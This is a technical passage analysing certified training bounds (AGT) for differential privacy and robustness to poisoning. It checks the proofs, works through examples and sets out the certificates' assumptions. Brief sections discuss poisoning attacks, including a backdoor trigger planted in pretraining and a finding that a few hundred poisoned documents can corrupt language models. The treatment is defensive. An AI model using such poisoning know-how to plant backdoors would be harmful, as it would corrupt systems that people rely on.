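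Sosnin and colleagues refer readers to a preprint by Wicker and colleagues for the full privacy analysis, but Wicker and colleagues do not check this condition there either.

**With interval bounds, the largest certified budgets for $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ differ by at most one.** To prove this, it is enough to show that AGT's box for $\mathcal{D}'$ with budget $n - 1$ always lies inside its box for $\mathcal{D}$ with budget $n$. Any answer certified for $n$ substitutions on $\mathcal{D}$ is then certified for at least $n - 1$ on $\mathcal{D}'$, and the same holds with the datasets swapped. Neither paper proves that the boxes are nested in this way, but there is a short proof by induction.

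Both boxes start as the same single point. Suppose they are nested before a training step. Interval arithmetic never gives a wider result for a narrower input, so each record that the two datasets share has a gradient range on $\mathcal{D}'$ that lies inside its range on $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\Sigma_m$ be the sum of the $m$ largest upper gradient limits in a batch of $b$ records, for one parameter. The upper limits on the average gradient are nested if

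$$\Sigma_{b-n+1}(\mathcal{D}') + (n-1)\kappa \;\le\; \Sigma_{b-n}(\mathcal{D}) + n\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the clipping level. Take the $b - n + 1$ terms on the left. If the substituted record is among them, set it aside; otherwise, set aside any one of them. Clipping ensures that this term is at most $\kappa$. The other $b - n$ terms belong to shared records, whose upper limits on $\mathcal{D}$ are at least as high, so they add up to at most $\Sigma_{b-n}(\mathcal{D})$. This proves the inequality.

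For example, let $b = 4$, $n = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, and suppose the upper limits on $\mathcal{D}$ are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The right-hand side is $0.3 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.5$. If $\mathcal{D}'$ replaces the last record with one whose limit is 0.5, the left-hand side is $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5$, which is also 1.5.

The same argument works for the lower limits, and the parameter update keeps the boxes nested. The final pass that certifies the answer also uses interval arithmetic, so the certificate carries over.

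The proof does not extend to CROWN, the method that replaces ranges with linear bounds, because CROWN can give a looser bound for a narrower range. Its usual rule bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ from below by $v$ if the range of $v$ extends farther above zero than below, and by 0 if it extends farther below. For the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) - v$ with $v$ in $[-1, 1.1]$, this gives a lower bound of 0. Narrowing the range to $[-1, 0.9]$ makes the rule use 0 instead of $v$, and the lower bound drops to −0.9. The preprint uses interval bounds, so this problem does not affect it.

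**Solver timeouts can break the slow-change property.** An exact solver has this property, because every dataset within $n - 1$ substitutions of $\mathcal{D}'$ is within $n$ of its neighbour $\mathcal{D}$. But Sosnin and colleagues stop the solver after an hour per problem and use the best bound found by then. The solver may finish for one dataset and stop early for its neighbour, so the certified budgets could differ by any amount. Treating unfinished problems as uncertified would not help, because the running time also depends on the data. The linear relaxations would need a separate proof of the property even without a time limit.

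**A coarse grid of budgets can also break it.** AGT needs a separate training run for each budget, so Wicker and colleagues compute boxes for only a few budgets and use binary search to find the largest one at which they can certify a query. On the film reviews, a single budget gave a sensitivity bound below the global value of 1, and using more than about ten budgets tightened the bound little.

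Suppose a company computes only the box for 15 substitutions. A query that is certified for exactly 15 on $\mathcal{D}$ may be certified for only 14 on $\mathcal{D}'$. The company has no box for 14, so it treats the query on $\mathcal{D}'$ as uncertified. The table then gives flip rates of 1.3% and 44.7%, and their ratio of about 35 is again far above the permitted 7.4.

### How large a jump is safe?

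The constants in the Cauchy mechanism are conservative. A substitution can shift the answer by at most $SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D})$, which is $\epsilon/6$ in units of the noise scale, and can change the noise scale by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$ in either direction. For Cauchy noise, the shift changes the logarithm of the density by at most $\epsilon/6$, and the change of scale changes it by at most $\beta$. With $\beta = \epsilon/6$, the total privacy loss is at most $\epsilon/3$, a third of the allowed $\epsilon$. The factor of 6 comes from a general formula that covers a family of noise distributions and is more cautious than Cauchy noise requires.

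Two neighbouring datasets can produce different predictions only if neither prediction is certified against even one substitution, and then both use the same noise scale. If the predictions are the same, only the noise scale can differ, and a difference of $d$ between the certified budgets adds at most $d\epsilon/6$ to the privacy loss. With the published constants, differences of up to six therefore keep the loss within $\epsilon$, so the certified budgets can be restricted to a grid that starts at zero and has gaps of at most six.

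The preprint recommends placing the budgets closer together at small values, where an extra certified substitution reduces the noise most. If ten budgets spaced this way reach 50, some later gaps could easily be wider than six. The doubled exponent in the preprint's formula also makes each jump count twice, so only gaps of up to three are safe with that formula.

A company with fine-grained budgets could instead use this slack to reduce the noise. If the noise has scale $2\,SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D})/\epsilon$ with $\beta = \epsilon/2$, the privacy loss is still at most $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 2$, the noise flips 20% of answers for $n' = 1$ and 8.4% for $n' = 2$, so the certificate starts to help at $n' = 2$ instead of $n' = 7$.

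For a 0/1 answer, the company does not need to add numerical noise at all. It can flip the answer directly with probability

$$p(n') = \frac{e^{-\epsilon n'}}{1 + e^{\epsilon}}$$

If two neighbouring datasets give different answers, $n' = 0$ for both, and each outcome is exactly $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely on one as on the other. If they give the same answer, their certified budgets differ by at most one, so the flip probabilities differ by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The probabilities of the unflipped answer differ by a smaller factor. At $\epsilon = 2$, the flip probability is 11.9% without a certificate, 1.6% for $n' = 1$ and 0.2% for $n' = 2$.

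Neither paper covers this method, which makes much better use of the certificates than Cauchy noise does. It also works with a coarse grid if $n'$ in the formula is the number of grid levels the query passes, because one substitution can change that number by at most one. It still requires the slow-change condition, so it does not solve the problem of solver timeouts.

With any of these methods, the company must keep the certified budget secret. Publishing "stable under 15 substitutions" next to each answer would reveal an exact number computed from private data.

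### The same noise with a smaller privacy loss

In the preprint, Wicker and colleagues also propose using the certificate in a different way. The service keeps the ordinary Laplace noise with scale $1/\epsilon$, so its answers are no more accurate than before, but it claims a smaller privacy loss $\epsilon^S$. Let $k^\star$ be the smallest budget for which the certificate fails. Their theorem states that the released answer is $(\epsilon^S, \delta)$-differentially private with

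$$\epsilon^S = \frac{\ell\, W_0(2\epsilon k^\star/\ell)}{k^\star}, \qquad \ell = \ln(2/\delta)$$

Here $W_0$ is the Lambert W function, which gives the solution $w$ of $w e^w = v$ for a positive number $v$.

The derivation asks at what privacy loss the smooth-sensitivity mechanism would add the same amount of noise. Setting the two Laplace scales equal gives

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon} = \frac{2\,SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D})}{\epsilon^S}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon^S = 2\epsilon\, SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D})$$

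The smooth sensitivity depends on $\beta$, which depends on $\epsilon^S$, so the unknown $\epsilon^S$ appears on both sides of the equation, once in an exponent. The Lambert function solves equations of this kind.

With $\epsilon = 2$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a certificate for 15 substitutions, $k^\star = 16$ and the formula gives $\epsilon^S = 1.03$. Part of this reduction comes from the preprint's exponent. With the correct bound $e^{-\beta n'}$, the same derivation gives

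$$\epsilon^S = \frac{2\ell\, W_0(\epsilon n'/\ell)}{n'}$$

which is 1.55 in this example. For fewer than nine substitutions, the result is larger than the original $\epsilon$ of 2.

A more basic problem is that differential privacy requires a single privacy loss that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, but $\epsilon^S$ depends on the dataset and the query. The mechanism always adds the same noise, so its worst-case privacy loss is unchanged. If two neighbouring datasets give different answers to a query, the service returns a 1 with probability 81.6% on one and 18.4% on the other. A privacy loss of 1.03 alone would allow at most 51.7% on the first, so the guarantee would need a $\delta$ of about 0.30 instead of $10^{-5}$.

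Wicker and colleagues describe their guarantees as local, meaning specific to a given prediction. That is a reasonable aim, but $\epsilon^S$ does not measure the local loss either. If replacing any single record leaves the answer unchanged, it also leaves the probabilities of both outcomes exactly the same, so the loss for that dataset and query is zero. The local loss is thus smaller than $\epsilon^S$, while the worst-case loss can be larger.

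On the retinal scans, most test images had an $\epsilon^S$ well below the original $\epsilon$. This shows many answers were stable, but does not prove the service was more private in the standard sense. In their 2025 account, Sosnin and colleagues leave out the theorem and use the certificates only to reduce the noise.

### Sensitivity across the half-moons

For a half-moons dataset of 3,000 points, Sosnin and colleagues mapped the bound on smooth sensitivity across the input plane. They trained a linear classifier on polynomial features for nine steps, each using the whole dataset, and computed bounds for every budget from 1 to 15. The privacy loss was $\epsilon = 2$ with $\delta = 0$.

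The sensitivity bound stayed at the global value of 1 along the decision boundary, where a small shift of the boundary changes the predictions. The bound was lower farther away, because moving the boundary that far took more substitutions. Tighter parameter bounds gave low sensitivity bounds over more of the plane. Wicker and colleagues found the same pattern for a small neural network that separated two clusters of points.

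Sosnin and colleagues report values several orders of magnitude below the global sensitivity. But with budgets up to 15 and $\beta = 1/3$, their theorem cannot give a bound below $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$, about 1/150 of the global sensitivity. The preprint's formula would give about 0.00002, which fits their description better, so the map may still use the preprint's exponent.

The map includes every budget from 1 to 15, so it has no gaps. Stopping at 15 is not a problem, because if two numbers differ by at most one, capping both at 15 keeps the difference at most one. The solver-based versions, which used windows of a single training step, satisfy the slow-change condition only if their bounds still satisfy it despite the relaxations and the one-hour limit. The paper's settings list no clipping level for this experiment, although the interval bounds for substitutions require one. The solver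 doesn't need clipping if the inserted points must come from a bounded region.

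## How much accuracy does private prediction keep, and can the model itself be released?

Private prediction is more accurate with noise scaled to AGT's bounds than with noise scaled to the global sensitivity, but this advantage shrinks when a service must answer many queries. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of bounds to add noise to the parameters, so that a company can publish the model itself. In the paper's tests, well-tuned private training was still more accurate than this method.

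### Adding noise during training

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \xi_t\Big)$$

Each entry of $\xi_t$ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Clipping limits how far one record can move the parameters in a step, and the noise masks a movement of that size. AGT clips each entry of the gradient separately, whereas DP-SGD limits the Euclidean norm of the whole gradient.

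Every parameter gets its own noise, so large models need large batches. With $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 parameters and batches of 100, the noise in the average gradient is about $C$ long, which is the greatest length the average gradient itself can have. Batches of 10,000 reduce the noise's length to about $C/100$.

After training, the company can publish the model and answer any number of queries, because nothing computed from the private parameters can reveal more about the records than the parameters do. But the model is less accurate, and the company has to fix the privacy level before training. Changing the level requires a new run, and Ghitu and Wicker point out that repeated runs can also compromise the privacy analysis. Sosnin and colleagues say that the noise can introduce discriminatory biases.

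### Adding noise to a vote

The subsample-and-aggregate approach does not change the training algorithm. The company splits its data into $T$ groups, trains a model on each, and adds noise to the models' vote. The best-known version is PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), introduced by Papernot and colleagues in 2016. As in the voting defence DPA, each record affects only one model and therefore only one vote.

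For a yes-or-no question, the company can add Laplace noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ to the number of "yes" votes. If the winning side has $m$ votes more than half, the noise reverses the result with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\epsilon m}$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise reverses a single model's answer ($m = 0.5$) 47.6% of the time. With 100 models and 70 votes for the winning side ($m = 20$), it reverses the result 6.8% of the time.

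Like DPA, PATE requires many models, each trained on a small share of the data. Every answer also uses up some privacy. To limit this, PATE can label public examples with the noisy votes and train another model, the student, on them. The company can publish the student, which answers further queries without additional privacy loss.

In 2020, van der Maaten and Hannun compared private prediction with private training and found that private training usually gave better accuracy for the same privacy loss. Wicker and colleagues cite the 2020 paper's explanation that the privacy accounting for private prediction was naive and not specific enough. This accounting scaled the noise to the worst case over all possible datasets, even where the actual model's answer was very stable. AGT's bounds address this problem, but each additional answer still adds to the privacy loss.

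### Experiments on scans and film reviews

In their preprint, Wicker and colleagues tested private prediction on three of the tasks they had used for removal: the two clusters of points, the retinal scans and the film reviews encoded by GPT-2. For the clusters, they computed sensitivity bounds at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. On the retinal scans, with batches of 5,000, accuracy on drusen before noise ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending on the clipping level. For small budgets, AGT certified well over 90% of predictions, as it did for removal. The review classifier was again nearly 80% accurate before noise, and AGT certified some of its predictions at budgets of up to 50. A training run on the reviews took 55 seconds with AGT and 25 seconds without it.

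As $\epsilon$ fell, noise scaled to the global sensitivity soon pushed accuracy on the scans towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Noise scaled to AGT's bounds kept accuracy high at much smaller values of $\epsilon$, and the film reviews showed the same pattern. In some cases the gain was more than 25%. The main experiments compared AGT only with global-sensitivity noise, so they don't show whether it beats an ensemble or DP-SGD. In the abstract of the version published at ICML 2025, Wicker and colleagues likewise claim an improvement only over global-sensitivity methods, and say their bounds can be orders of magnitude tighter.

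### Does accuracy hold at a tenth of the privacy loss?

For the retinal scans, Wicker and colleagues report high accuracy with $\epsilon$ up to ten times smaller than global-sensitivity noise allows. They do not claim that this accuracy is close to the noise-free level, and they do not say how much smaller $\epsilon$ can be for the film reviews.

For a single query, Laplace noise scaled to the global sensitivity flips 5% of answers at $\epsilon = 4.61$. The table shows what a tenfold reduction requires by listing the $\epsilon$ at which Cauchy noise with a certificate reaches the same flip rate. The last column uses the preprint's formula for smooth sensitivity, whose exponent is about twice as large as it should be.

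| Certified substitutions | $\epsilon$ for 5% flipped answers | Reduction from 4.61 | Reduction with the preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.14 | 2.2 times | 4.0 times |
| 20 | 1.24 | 3.7 times | 6.8 times |
| 50 | 0.58 | 7.9 times | 14 times |

With the correct formula, a tenfold reduction requires a certificate for 67 substitutions, compared with 33 under the preprint's formula. If the experiment used the preprint's formula, the reported factor may be too high.

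Accuracy over a whole test set also depends on the queries without certificates. At $\epsilon = 0.58$, Cauchy noise flips 48.5% of the answers to those queries. If one query in ten has no certificate and the others withstand 50 substitutions, the overall flip rate is 9.3%, compared with 5% if every query withstood 50 substitutions.

A better mechanism could make the claim true. If the company flips answers directly, with the probability $e^{-\epsilon n'}/(1 + e^{\epsilon})$ derived earlier, a certificate for only 10 substitutions gives a 5% flip rate at $\epsilon = 0.22$, a 21-fold reduction.

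### A comparison with ensembles

Ghitu and Wicker extended private prediction with AGT to regression and compared it with ensembles. A predicted number, such as a house price, may have no upper limit, so its global sensitivity can be infinite, whereas a yes-or-no answer can change by at most 1. AGT can still give a finite bound on the sensitivity, because clipping limits how far training can move the parameters even if every record changes.

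One test used 20,640 records of Californian house values and a network with 64 hidden neurons. At $\epsilon = 1$, AGT's average error was 4.5 times lower than with global-sensitivity noise. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ instead of 0, its squared error was more than 30 times lower. But a plain ensemble had the lowest error with $\delta = 0$, and an ensemble with AGT bounds on each model had the lowest with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that AGT beats PATE by several orders of magnitude.

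The housing model was also a poor predictor. Its squared error without noise was 0.94, apparently on a scale where always predicting the average price would give about 1. For $\epsilon \ge 2$, the best private method came within 0.06 of the noise-free error, so it may have been no better than always predicting the average.

### The privacy cost of a hundred answers

Under basic composition, the privacy losses of separate answers add up. A hundred answers at $\epsilon = 2$ have a total loss of 200, which gives no meaningful protection. To keep the total at 2, the company must limit the loss to 0.02 per answer. The table shows how often different methods then flip an answer.

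| Method | Flipped answers at $\epsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|
| One model, Laplace noise | 49.5% |
| One model, Cauchy noise, certified for 50 substitutions | 49.9% |
| One model, direct flipping, certified for 50 substitutions | 18.2% |
| 1,000 models, 700 of which agree | 0.9% |

The certificate helps very little with Cauchy noise here. The noise scale is $6e^{-\epsilon n'/6}/\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ increases the noise and also makes each certified substitution reduce it by less. Reducing the flip rate to 5% would take a certificate for about 2,470 substitutions with Cauchy noise, or 115 with direct flipping. The ensemble does much better because a single record changes only one of its 1,000 votes, though the example assumes that models trained on a thousandth of the data still mostly agree.

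A model trained with DP-SGD at $\epsilon = 2$ can answer any number of queries for a total privacy loss of 2, whereas the loss from private prediction grows with each query answered. Private prediction therefore suits services that answer few queries or use a limited number of answers to train a student model.

More careful accounting helps somewhat. For $k$ answers with loss $\epsilon_0$ each, the advanced composition theorem gives a total of

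$$\epsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\,\epsilon_0\,(e^{\epsilon_0} - 1)$$

if the company accepts a small failure probability $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a total of 2, each of the hundred answers can use 0.0385 instead of 0.02. Direct flipping with a certificate for 50 substitutions then changes 7.2% of answers. The theorem helps only when the loss per answer is small. At $\epsilon_0 = 2$, it gives a total of about 1,370, far worse than simple addition.

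Training on a secret random sample of the data can also reduce the privacy loss, because any given record probably isn't in the sample. If the sample contains one record in 64, an answer with a loss of 4.71 for the sample has a loss of only 1 for the full dataset. Ghitu and Wicker use this effect, but they keep the same sample after training, so the reduction applies once to the whole set of answers, not to each answer. For a hundred such answers, the guaranteed total loss is about 467, not 100.

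### What audits measure

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and an audit looks for a lower limit by attacking the system. Suppose an attacker has to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. If the attacker says "yes" for 60% of records that were included and 20% of those that were not, the definition of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ implies

$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 1.1$$

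If the proof guarantees only $\epsilon = 8$, either the proof is loose or a better attack exists.

Sosnin and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Chadha and colleagues as evidence that privacy analyses of private prediction are not tight, meaning that the proven limits on leakage are higher than the leakage the audit's attacks could demonstrate. They cite similar findings for differential privacy in general. The Cauchy mechanism with AGT has such a gap by design. Its true loss per answer, as calculated earlier, is at most $\epsilon/3$ with a fine enough grid of budgets, so no audit could measure more than a third of the stated loss.

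### Whose data the guarantee covers

In the film-review experiment, Wicker and colleagues assume that GPT-2 was originally trained only on public data that did not include the reviews used for fine-tuning. The guarantee therefore covers only those reviews, not GPT-2's earlier training data. If a web page in that earlier data contained someone's personal details, the guarantee does not limit what the service may reveal about that person. In the retinal experiment, the drusen scans are private, and the scans from the first stage of training count as public.

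The guarantee also applies per record, so it is weaker for a person who contributed several records. At a loss of $\epsilon$ per record, someone who wrote five of the reviews has a guarantee of $5\epsilon$.

### Turning parameter bounds into a private model

All these methods for private prediction with AGT keep the model secret. Ghitu and Wicker's other method, Abstract Gradient Sampling (AGS), releases the parameters after adding noise to each one. It treats the list of parameters as the answer to a single query.

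AGS first runs AGT for several budgets. Let $L_i^n$ and $U_i^n$ be the limits on parameter $i$ in the box for budget $n$, and let $p$ be the number of parameters. A dataset within $n$ substitutions of the original gives parameters in the box for $n$, and each of its neighbours gives parameters in the box for $n + 1$. The total distance between the two lists of parameters is therefore at most

$$A^n = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \max\big(U_i^{n+1} - L_i^n,\; U_i^n - L_i^{n+1}\big)$$

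As in private prediction, AGS gives less weight to distant datasets and takes the maximum:

$$u = \max_n\; e^{-\beta n} A^n$$

The theorem for $\delta = 0$ requires Cauchy noise of scale $6u/\epsilon$ on each parameter, with $\beta \le \epsilon/(6p)$. A second version uses Laplace noise and needs $\delta > 0$.

Suppose a model has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and AGT proves that $n$ substitutions can move each by at most $0.01n$. Then $A^n = 0.02(2n + 1)$. At $\epsilon = 2$, $\beta$ is 1/6 and the maximum is $u = 0.096$. The noise scale is then 0.29, which is larger than the magnitude of the second weight. The bound $A^n$ grows with $n$ even if one substitution never moves a weight by more than 0.01, because the boxes do not record which models come from neighbouring datasets.

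The experiments used a smaller noise scale, $2u/\epsilon$, with $\beta = \epsilon/(2p)$. The theorem as stated does not cover this choice, but a tighter calculation does. A shift of $u$ adds at most $\epsilon/2$ to the privacy loss. Changing the noise scale by a factor of $e^{\beta}$ adds at most $\beta$ for each of the $p$ parameters, or $\epsilon/2$ in total. In the two-weight example, the smaller scale reduces the noise from 0.29 to 0.037.

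AGS works best for small models because more parameters make the sum $A^n$ larger and $\beta$ smaller. With 45 parameters and $\epsilon = 1$, datasets 50 substitutions away still have 57% of the full weight, so AGS needs bounds that remain useful for very large budgets. On handwritten digits, Ghitu and Wicker computed boxes for up to 4,096 substitutions.

The proof requires the bound $u$ to change slowly between neighbouring datasets, but valid boxes do not always ensure this, contrary to what Ghitu and Wicker say. The earlier example with CROWN showed that valid bounds can be looser for a narrower range. This gap probably does not affect their tests with linear classifiers, where CROWN has no ReLUs to approximate in the forward pass. For their film-review tests, which use a hidden layer, the condition needs a separate proof.

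AGS can also add noise and release the parameters at several points during training. After each release, AGT can restart from a box of width zero, because the next stage starts from parameters that are already public. This stops the bounds from growing, but the privacy losses of all the releases add up. On census records, accuracy was about 82% with few releases, but at a total privacy loss of $\epsilon = 10$, it fell below about 78% with four releases. Always guessing the more common class gave 74.6%.

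### How AGS compares with DP-SGD

Ghitu and Wicker derive conditions under which AGS has a smaller error than DP-SGD. These conditions assume a loss with a single parameter and constant curvature, and they contain an unspecified constant, so they can't be used to predict which method will have the smaller error on a real model. They also assume that the privacy losses of DP-SGD's steps add up, although better accounting exists when $\delta > 0$.

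The experiments used three datasets and released each model once:

| Task | Private records | Parameters | Result for AGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of points | 200 | 9 | With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, ahead of matched DP-SGD and PATE from $\epsilon = 5$, and by more than 20 percentage points at $\epsilon = 20$ |
| Handwritten digits, 0 to 4 | 28,596 | 45 | With $\delta = 0$, ahead of matched DP-SGD from $\epsilon = 5$, and level with the noise-free model at $\epsilon = 15$ |
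| Film reviews | 20,000 | 18 | With $\delta = 0$, level with the noise-free model at $\epsilon = 5$; with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, more than 10 points ahead of PATE for $\epsilon$ from 1.5 to 7 |

"Matched" means that DP-SGD used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as AGS, and that its privacy losses were simply added up. The digit and review models trained for 1,000 steps. That suits AGS, which adds noise once, but DP-SGD has to divide a total privacy loss of 1 across all the steps, leaving 0.001 per step.

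The result reversed when the settings and accounting were chosen for DP-SGD. Tuned DP-SGD beat AGS on both the digits and the reviews, and was as accurate as the noise-free model even at $\epsilon = 1$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, matched DP-SGD needed only better accounting to do the same. The abstract's claim that AGS "can outperform standard private learners" under matched conditions is therefore correct, but a developer would have little reason to accept those conditions.

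The cluster result uses $\epsilon = 20$, which allows one person's record to make an outcome almost 500 million times as likely, so its privacy guarantee means very little. The digit and review models used eight principal components as inputs, and the paper doesn't say whether those came from public data. If they came from the private records, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover computing them.

AGS may be more useful as part of a larger system. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a language encoder with DP-SGD on 62,349 sentences from film reviews, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the network instead of all its weights. They then trained a classifier with 18 parameters on the encoder's output and released it with AGS. The combination came within 4 percentage points of the 94.3% accuracy of non-private fine-tuning. DP-SGD alone did better in most settings, but the combination did better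 in a test with only 10,000 sentences. AGS needs one AGT run for each budget, so with nearly ten budgets it takes at least ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

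## What do the guarantees assume, and could they reach today's large models?

An AGT certificate compares the actual training run with runs that differ only in their training data. The random starting parameters, the order of the data and the training settings must be the same in every run, and common practice often breaks these conditions. The certified networks are also much smaller than language models, which a few hundred poisoned documents can corrupt.

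### One random seed at a time

A random seed determines the starting parameters and the data order. In their paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to one specific seed.

The two-weight network from earlier, $f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, shows why. After one step, AGT certified the answer "yes" at $x = 1$, meaning an output above 0.4. If another seed starts $w_1$ at −1, the ReLU outputs 0, both gradients are 0, and training never moves either weight. The answer is then "no", even with unpoisoned data.

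The original certificate is still valid for the model that the company uses, but a company that retrains with a new seed needs a new certificate. If a developer trains with ten seeds and keeps the most accurate model, different data might have led the developer to keep a different one. The developer can account for this by running AGT for all ten seeds and accepting an answer only if all ten runs certify it.

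Testing random seeds can also support a statistical claim. If AGT certifies the same answer for each of 20 randomly drawn seeds, one can be 95% confident that it would certify that answer for at least 86% of all seeds.

AGT could instead cover many starting points by beginning with a wide box, but the box would soon become too loose. In the earlier one-parameter model, a starting range 0.1 wide grows to about 4.2 after 20 steps, while actual training shrinks a starting difference of 0.1 to about 0.001. In a neural network, swapping two hidden neurons changes the list of parameters but not the function, and a box around both lists also contains networks that compute something quite different.

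### The place of each example in the data order

The proofs assume that a replacement example takes the original's place in the same batch and that a deleted example's place stays empty, but ordinary training software often breaks both assumptions.

Suppose a program reads 10,000 records in order, in batches of 100, and someone deletes the first record. Every later record moves up one place, so each batch except the last loses its first record and gains the first record of the next batch. Interval AGT with a substitution budget of one covers these batches because it allows one replacement in each. The last batch is one record short and needs separate treatment.

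Shuffling makes the problem much worse. Even with the same seed, a shuffling routine may order 9,999 records completely differently from 10,000. Almost every batch then has different contents, so the certificate doesn't apply. A developer can prevent this by giving each record a permanent place in the order.

AGT doesn't need a fixed order if it bounds the gradients of the whole dataset at every step. In the electricity experiment, that means bounding about 205 times as many gradients per step.

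The bounds would also be looser if the order of the data were unknown. Suppose half the labels in the one-parameter model are 0 and half are 2. The average label in a batch of 100 could then be anything from 0 to 2, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 produces a range 0.4 wide, even without an attacker. With a known order and one altered label, the range after one step was 0.002 wide. Using the whole dataset in every batch, as in the handwritten-digit experiment, avoids the problem but is impractical for very large datasets.

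### Settings and preprocessing that depend on the data

The guarantees assume that the attacker can't influence the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps. Developers often choose these by testing several options on held-out data, which an attacker may also have altered. Suppose a learning rate of 0.1 gives 901 correct answers on held-out examples and a rate of 0.05 gives 900. Flipping one label on which the two models disagree can reverse the choice. The developer would then use the model trained at 0.05, which a certificate for 0.1 doesn't cover.

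The developer can solve this by choosing the settings on trusted data. Otherwise, they can run AGT once for each option and require every run to certify the same answer. Early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling, needs no extra runs because AGT produces a valid box after every step, so the developer can check the answer at each possible stopping point.

Preprocessing can also spread the effect of one altered record. Many programs subtract the average of each feature before training. If an attacker replaces one of 1,000 incomes with 10 billion, the average rises by about 10 million and all 1,000 inputs change, but the budget counts only one of them. Fixing the subtracted values in advance prevents this.

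A similar problem can arise inside the network. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) assume that each example's loss doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values using averages over the batch, breaks this assumption because one altered example changes the gradients of the others. The aggregation step doesn't account for that.

### Trust in earlier training

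In the retinal and steering experiments, AGT covered only the fine-tuning of the last layers and assumed that the earlier layers were clean. If an attacker had poisoned the first stage of the retinal training so that a small mark on a scan made the network classify the eye as healthy, AGT might still certify that prediction as stable for a marked scan of a diseased eye. The certificate would be correct, because no permitted change to the fine-tuning data would alter the prediction, but the prediction would still be the error the attacker intended.

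This assumption is hard to justify for models trained on public text. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were a share of the training data about 1,700 times smaller.

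### Rounding

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. If this sum is an upper limit, the computed limit is slightly too low. Rigorous interval software therefore rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, whereas standard matrix routines round to the nearest number.

Sosnin and colleagues do not say whether AGT's bounds account for rounding errors. They cite earlier certification work by Singh and colleagues that does, but only because it also used linear bounds with interval coefficients. Their code is public, so a user can check how it rounds. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the looseness of the bounds, so the main risk is to certificates that hold by a very small margin.

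Rounding can also make two training runs with the same data and seed give slightly different results. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the order can change the rounded sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Widening the ranges at every step by the largest possible rounding error would cover all these runs. This would loosen the bounds much more in the 16-bit formats common in large-model training than in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, for instance, the next number above 1 is about 1.008.

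The exact method also has a small numerical gap. It predicts one class if a test example's score is at least 0, and the other if the score is at or below a tiny negative number. If a poisoned dataset gives any test example a score between these two thresholds, the solver excludes the dataset, even if it is a successful attack. This is unlikely to have affected the published results, but it means the method is sound only up to a tolerance. Allowing either prediction within the gap would fix this, although the solver might then count too many errors.

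### How the optimisation problems grow

Solvers give much tighter bounds than intervals, but their problems grow quickly. Sosnin and colleagues list the growth rates for a network with $L$ layers of $W$ neurons, trained for $T$ steps with $B$ examples per batch, on $N$ examples with $M$ features each:

$$\text{binary variables: } WLBT + N$$

$$\text{continuous variables, exact products: } W^2LT + WLBT + NM$$

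$$\text{continuous variables, linearised products: } W^2LBT + NM$$

The first line applies only to the versions that keep binary variables. The term $W^2LT$ counts the copies of the weights, and linearising the products multiplies it by the batch size.

The table applies these formulas to a small network with two layers of 50 neurons, trained for 100 steps with batches of 100. It leaves out constant factors and the terms for storing the dataset.

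| Setting | Binary variables | Continuous variables, exact products | Continuous variables, linearised products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1.5 million | 50 million |
| Twice the width | 2 million | 4 million | 200 million |
| Twice the batch size | 2 million | 2.5 million | 100 million |
| Twice the steps | 2 million | 3 million | 100 million |

Large batches therefore help interval AGT but make the solver's task harder.

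In the half-moons experiment, the largest run the solver bounded exactly had ten parameters and 14 steps, or 140 parameter copies. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an open family of language models, trained for about 142,000 steps, so encoding its run would take about $10^{15}$ copies. Splitting the run into windows of one step would reduce each problem to billions of variables, but the solver would still need two optimisations per parameter in every window.

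### The distance between interval AGT and a language model

Interval AGT scales much better but is still far from handling a language model. The steering experiment updated about 120,000 parameters, if it used the standard PilotNet layout. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained has 13 billion, about 100,000 times as many, and companies train much larger ones.

The number of steps is a more basic obstacle, because the excess in the bounds compounds at each step. Most of the AGT runs described earlier had at most about 1,000 steps. If each step multiplied the width of the box by 1.0001, an early excess would grow by about 10% over 1,000 steps, but about 1.5 million-fold over 142,000 steps.

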